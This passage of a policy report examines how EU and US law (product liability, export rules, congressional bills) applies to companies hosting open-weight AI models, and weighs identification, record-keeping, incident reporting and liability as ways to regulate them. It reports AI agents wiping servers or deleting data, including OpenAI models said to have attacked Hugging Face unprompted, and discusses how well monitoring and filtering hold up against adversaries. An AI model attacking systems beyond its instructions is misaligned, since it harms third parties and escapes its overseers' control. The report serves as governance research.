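The revised directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for certain damage from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it counts software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a model for free would probably be exempt, but a company that charges for access to it would not. If a company builds free software into a commercial product and a defect in that software injures someone, the injured person can sue the company but not the volunteer who supplied it.

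It is less clear whether a host counts as a manufacturer. A host that sells a model under its own brand is more likely to count than one that openly resells Moonshot's. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can also claim against the importer, and a court might treat a host that brings a Chinese model to European customers as the importer. A distributor can be liable if it fails to identify a responsible company within a month of being asked.

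Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a company that substantially modifies a product takes on a manufacturer's liability. Gomes argues that this covers companies that deploy modified models. The directive doesn't have the one-third threshold that applies under the AI Act, so a host that removed a model's refusals could face product liability without becoming a provider under that Act.

Three limits make the directive less useful against harmful agents. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company whose servers an agent wiped would need another legal basis. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not property or data used only for work. The claimant must show that the product was defective. A court might well find a defect if an agent deleted a stranger's family photos while doing an unrelated task, but a defect would be harder to show if a criminal told the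 agent to delete them, because the product arguably did what its user asked.

Under the directive, a host can't use its standard terms to limit what it owes an injured person, so a clause such as OpenRouter's $100 minimum cap wouldn't protect it against that person's claim. Courts can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence, but only evidence it has, and a host with zero data retention may have very little.

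### Duties in the United States

US federal law requires online service companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know about it. The law covers companies that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network, which probably includes hosts. A company that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $600,000 for a first offense, or $850,000 if it has at least 100 million monthly users. A company that files a report must preserve its contents for a year, even if it normally deletes customers' data.

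This law does not require companies to search for such material. A host that runs no filter and stores no prompts will rarely learn of any to report. The reporting duty also has little to do with agents that break into networks.

US sanctions bar American companies from serving certain people, organizations and countries. This gives hosts a reason to know who their customers are, but sanctions don't stop someone who isn't on a sanctions list from using an agent to attack others.

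In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained powerful AI models. The department did not finalize the rule before the Biden administration ended, and as a proposal it is not binding. The rule was based on two executive orders. President Trump has since revoked the one on AI, but the other, from 2021, concerns foreign hackers' use of American cloud services and could still support the identification requirement.

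Even if the proposal had been finalized, it might not have covered most hosts. It would have applied to services that let customers run software of their own choice, such as rented servers. Together AI's processor clusters fit that description, but an endpoint that serves one model probably doesn't. If so, a customer could have avoided the identity check by using such an endpoint and paying per token.

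AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models. Chae and colleagues note that California's law mainly applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law defines a developer as a company that trains such a model, so a host that only serves one isn't a developer.

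The Trump administration also reviews advanced models before release, but it hadn't published its framework by mid-October 2026. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists which models the framework covers as an unanswered question. Hosts therefore can't tell from a public rule whether the framework would affect an open-weight model they serve.

### The chip rule

A US export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, regulates some companies that run computers for others. The Commerce Department's export-control agency (BIS 2026) said the rule would stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on access to American chips.

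According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a license to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if a data center starts serving such customers after the chips arrive. Data centers that were already serving them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

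The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI processor, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. That would be enough to run about 30 copies of Kimi K3, at 24 processors each. Companies must also add together the performance of data centers that are networked to work as one.

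It is unclear whether the BIS rule covers selling access to a model. BIS's announcement refers to "remote computing arrangements" and doesn't mention replies sold by the token. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) similarly describes the rule as covering foreign data centers that offer remote access to computing power. The rule applies to computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company, which could include a host running its processors to answer that company's requests. But a customer who buys tokens shares processors with many others, so it is hard to say how many chips that customer is using, and a threshold based on chips suits rented clusters better.

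An ordinary customer would fall far below the threshold under either reading. A host with a very large Chinese customer might want legal advice, or could raise the question with BIS during the public comment period, which ends on January 19, 2027. Running a Chinese company's open weights for customers elsewhere probably doesn't count as providing computing power to that company, but renting it a cluster for its own service could.

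The rule requires hosts to look into who owns their largest customers, but not what those customers' agents do. The license requirement depends on where a customer has its headquarters and how much computing power it gets. A criminal in a country outside the embargo could attack hospitals without triggering the requirement, while a Chinese company translating novels might trigger it if it used enough computing power. The rule has an exception for commercial recommender systems, so the type of use can matter, but that exception would not help a host detect an attack.

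Another set of export terms comes closer to a check on use. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that applicants must describe how the chips' recipient will identify its customers and prevent remote access for military or weapons purposes. Applicants must also list intended remote users in countries including Belarus, China and Cuba. These terms apply to companies seeking an export license for particular chips, so they wouldn't affect a host whose processors are all in the United States.

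The November rule also removed a January 2025 export category for AI model weights. That category never covered published weights, so its removal doesn't change what hosts may do with open models.

### Bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals in Congress, as of early December 2026, for regulating the most advanced models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

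| Proposal | Status | Main requirements | Duties on hosts in the published comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version from Representative Lori Trahan | Independent evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | None mentioned |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on December 3 | Government approval before a developer releases an advanced model | None mentioned |
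| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties | Government testers inside AI companies, binding safety standards, and liability for developers | None mentioned |

The other published descriptions also focus on developers. The original FRONTIER Act, from July, set requirements based on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports from "frontier labs". An earlier federal draft did not directly cover most companies that deploy AI, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

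None of these descriptions includes a requirement for hosts to identify customers, keep records or look for harmful agents. A bill could still cover hosts through its definitions. For example, hosts would have to follow the SAFE AI Act's rules if its final text defined "developer" to include anyone who offers a model to the public.

The MONITOR Act's definitions would matter most for foreign models. If the Act required only developers to get approval for their models, a US host could presumably keep serving a Chinese model that nobody had submitted. If it required approval before anyone could offer a model to Americans, hosts would have to refuse unapproved models, and the government could limit the use of weights it couldn't recall.

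The government's power to block dangerous models raises a similar problem, because an order to Moonshot would not stop other companies from running Kimi K3. To have much effect on an open-weight model, the order would also have to apply to hosts and routers, and even then people could run the model themselves.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower bill from July, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). A developer can do this on its own service but not to copies of the model that others run. A similar duty on hosts would be much easier to carry out, because each host can shut down the copies it runs.

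The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That might cover agents that break into a stranger's server without instructions, such as the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face. For an open-weight model, though, the developer may be abroad, and a host or customer may have changed the model. Hashim and colleagues don't report any liability for the host.

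If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, the government would get its emergency powers almost immediately, but hosts would have 18 months to prepare before most other measures took effect.

### Whether hosts could carry out new duties

Ansari's review suggests that many of the necessary tools exist. Of the 15 mechanisms with a commercial technical basis, four are for monitoring, four for verification and seven for enforcement. They include identifying accounts, filtering output, limiting the rate of requests and shutting down a running service. Among the mechanisms without such a basis is proving mathematically which model produced a reply, which still needs research.

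Ansari based these ratings on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS, and they hold only for a cooperative host and a user of low to medium capability. Ansari also tested each mechanism against 12 types of adversary, combining three levels of skill with four roles, such as user or deployer. Output filtering was adequate against two types, partly effective against five and inadequate against five. No mechanism was adequate against a highly capable, state-level organization that ran the model itself.

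A second researcher rated seven of the 20 mechanisms on the four-step scale. Five ratings matched and the other two differed by one step, so the broad result is fairly reliable for the companies in the review.

Because the ratings depend on the host's cooperation, a law would need a way to check hosts as well as their customers. A dishonest host could report that it screened every request when it had screened none. The Dragos study found companies breaking simpler promises. A regulator could send test requests, as Dragos did, or require the sealed hardware that some private hosts already use. Ansari expects that certifying which program ran inside such hardware could become practical for large providers in two or three years.

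Gomes argues that when a government limits access without offering a supervised alternative, demand moves to informal channels, foreign providers and people's own computers, where there could be less oversight. Countries with few AI processors would also lose one of their main ways to build local services. Gomes would prefer safeguards in the hardware, such as chips that can certify what they are running, along with an international body to oversee them.

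Gomes supports this argument with evidence from related markets. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions on valuable technology, but an identity check is a much smaller obstacle than an export ban, so the examples don't show how many customers would leave a host that required one.

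Gomes's argument can also support regulating hosts. One of the three policies Gomes considers combines restriction with "governed alternatives", such as monitored cloud services with subsidized access. Gomes expects this to keep more activity where someone can audit it. A host with moderate rules could be such an alternative, because it offers capable models cheaply to people who can't afford the hardware. If the rules became too burdensome, more of those people would leave, and the host would see less of what they did.

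### The case for making hosts liable

A host earns money from every request and decides how much to spend on supervision, but if an agent attacks someone, the victim usually pays for the damage. Suppose monitoring would cost a host $1 million a year and prevent half of the $4 million in harm that its customers' agents cause. Society would gain $1 million overall, but the host would lose $1 million. If the host had to pay for the harm, it would have a good reason to monitor, because doing so would cut its total costs from $4 million to $3 million.

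Gomes similarly argues that liability gives commercial companies a financial reason to act, which technical safeguards alone don't provide. Liability has little effect on people who run models on their own hardware without selling anything.

The effect of making hosts liable depends on what a victim has to prove. If a host were liable only for misuse it knew about, it could protect itself by looking at as little as possible, and sealed hardware would make that easy. If a host were liable for all harm, even careful hosts would pay for attacks they couldn't have detected, and they might refuse customers whose work resembled hacking, including security researchers. A negligence rule, under which a host pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, avoids both problems but requires courts or regulators to decide what reasonable care is.

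A regulator could make this easier by publishing a minimum standard. The standard might require hosts to run a filter for cyberattacks, answer outside reports within a few hours, and suspend accounts when the evidence is strong. A host that could show it had complied would have a defense in court. However, filters would need regular updates, or the standard would soon protect hosts that used outdated ones.

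Liability does less to deter a host with little money. A company with $500,000 in assets can't pay a $4 million judgment, so it may risk being sued. Compulsory insurance would help, since an insurer would have a reason to ask how the host supervises its customers. Insurers might find such policies hard to price, because there is little data on how often agents cause harm.

### Four ways to regulate hosts

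The table compares liability with three other designs.

| Design | What it would add | Burden on small hosts | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Bans that are harder to evade, and a name for investigators | High if it covers every customer, moderate above a spending threshold | Weak, unless other countries adopt similar checks |
| Record-keeping | Evidence of which accounts were active during an attack | Low for metadata, high for full text | Investigators may need help from another government |
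| Incident reporting | Warnings to victims and other hosts | Low, because hosts report only what they find | Fairly good, because governments can pass on warnings |
| Liability | A financial reason to supervise customers | Potentially ruinous without insurance or a cap | Weak against a host with no local assets |

A law could require companies that host models to verify their customers' identities, as Egan and Heim proposed for customers doing large training runs. If each check cost $2, verifying someone who makes OpenRouter's minimum purchase of $5 would cost 40% of the sale, so it is important to exempt accounts below some spending threshold. Identity checks would do little to stop attackers who use stolen keys, as those behind the LAMEHUG malware probably did, and would not prevent accidents by honest customers.

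The cost of record-keeping depends on what a host has to keep. A host with ten million requests a day could store the time, account, model and token count of each in about 200 bytes, or 2 gigabytes a day. A year of these records would take up 730 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. If each request contained 100,000 tokens at about four bytes per token, keeping the full text would take 4 terabytes a day, although the host could save space by storing repeated text once. Full text would be far more attractive to thieves, but metadata alone wouldn't be enough to establish what an agent did.

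An incident-reporting rule would require a host that discovered a serious attack to tell a government agency, perhaps within 72 hours, and the agency would warn other hosts. These warnings could provide the shared alerts that more than doubled the effect of oversight in the earlier displacement estimate. Hosts might also worry less about antitrust law, because they would send information to the government instead of to competitors. The agency would need to pass on urgent warnings within minutes, since an AI agent can move to another host almost immediately.

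The duty to report child sexual abuse material shows the main weakness of this design, because a host that doesn't look for the material has nothing to report. A reporting law could partly solve this by giving outsiders a way to notify hosts of attacks and requiring the hosts to investigate. Even a host with no filter would then learn of the attacks reported to it.

Incident reporting is probably the best place to start. It is cheap for small hosts, doesn't require customers to prove their identity, and can help with accidents as well as deliberate attacks. The reports would be more useful if hosts also kept basic metadata. A negligence rule would then give hosts a reason to look for attacks, though lawmakers might want to see a few years of incident reports before deciding what reasonable care should include. Identity checks could apply to large accounts and resellers, where they cost less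 relative to the sale.

Exempting small hosts from these rules would give attackers a good reason to choose them. Ansari describes another proposal, from O'Keefe and Frazier, under which some rules would take effect only once AI had made compliance cheap enough. A router already handles small hosts' requests and customer accounts, so it could also keep the records, run the filter and send the reports for them.

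Regulating routers would also help with foreign hosts. A US law could require OpenRouter to list only hosts that meet the minimum standard, wherever they are. A host in Singapore would then have to comply to reach OpenRouter's customers, even though an American court might struggle to collect a judgment from it. But it could still sell directly to customers or through a router in another country.
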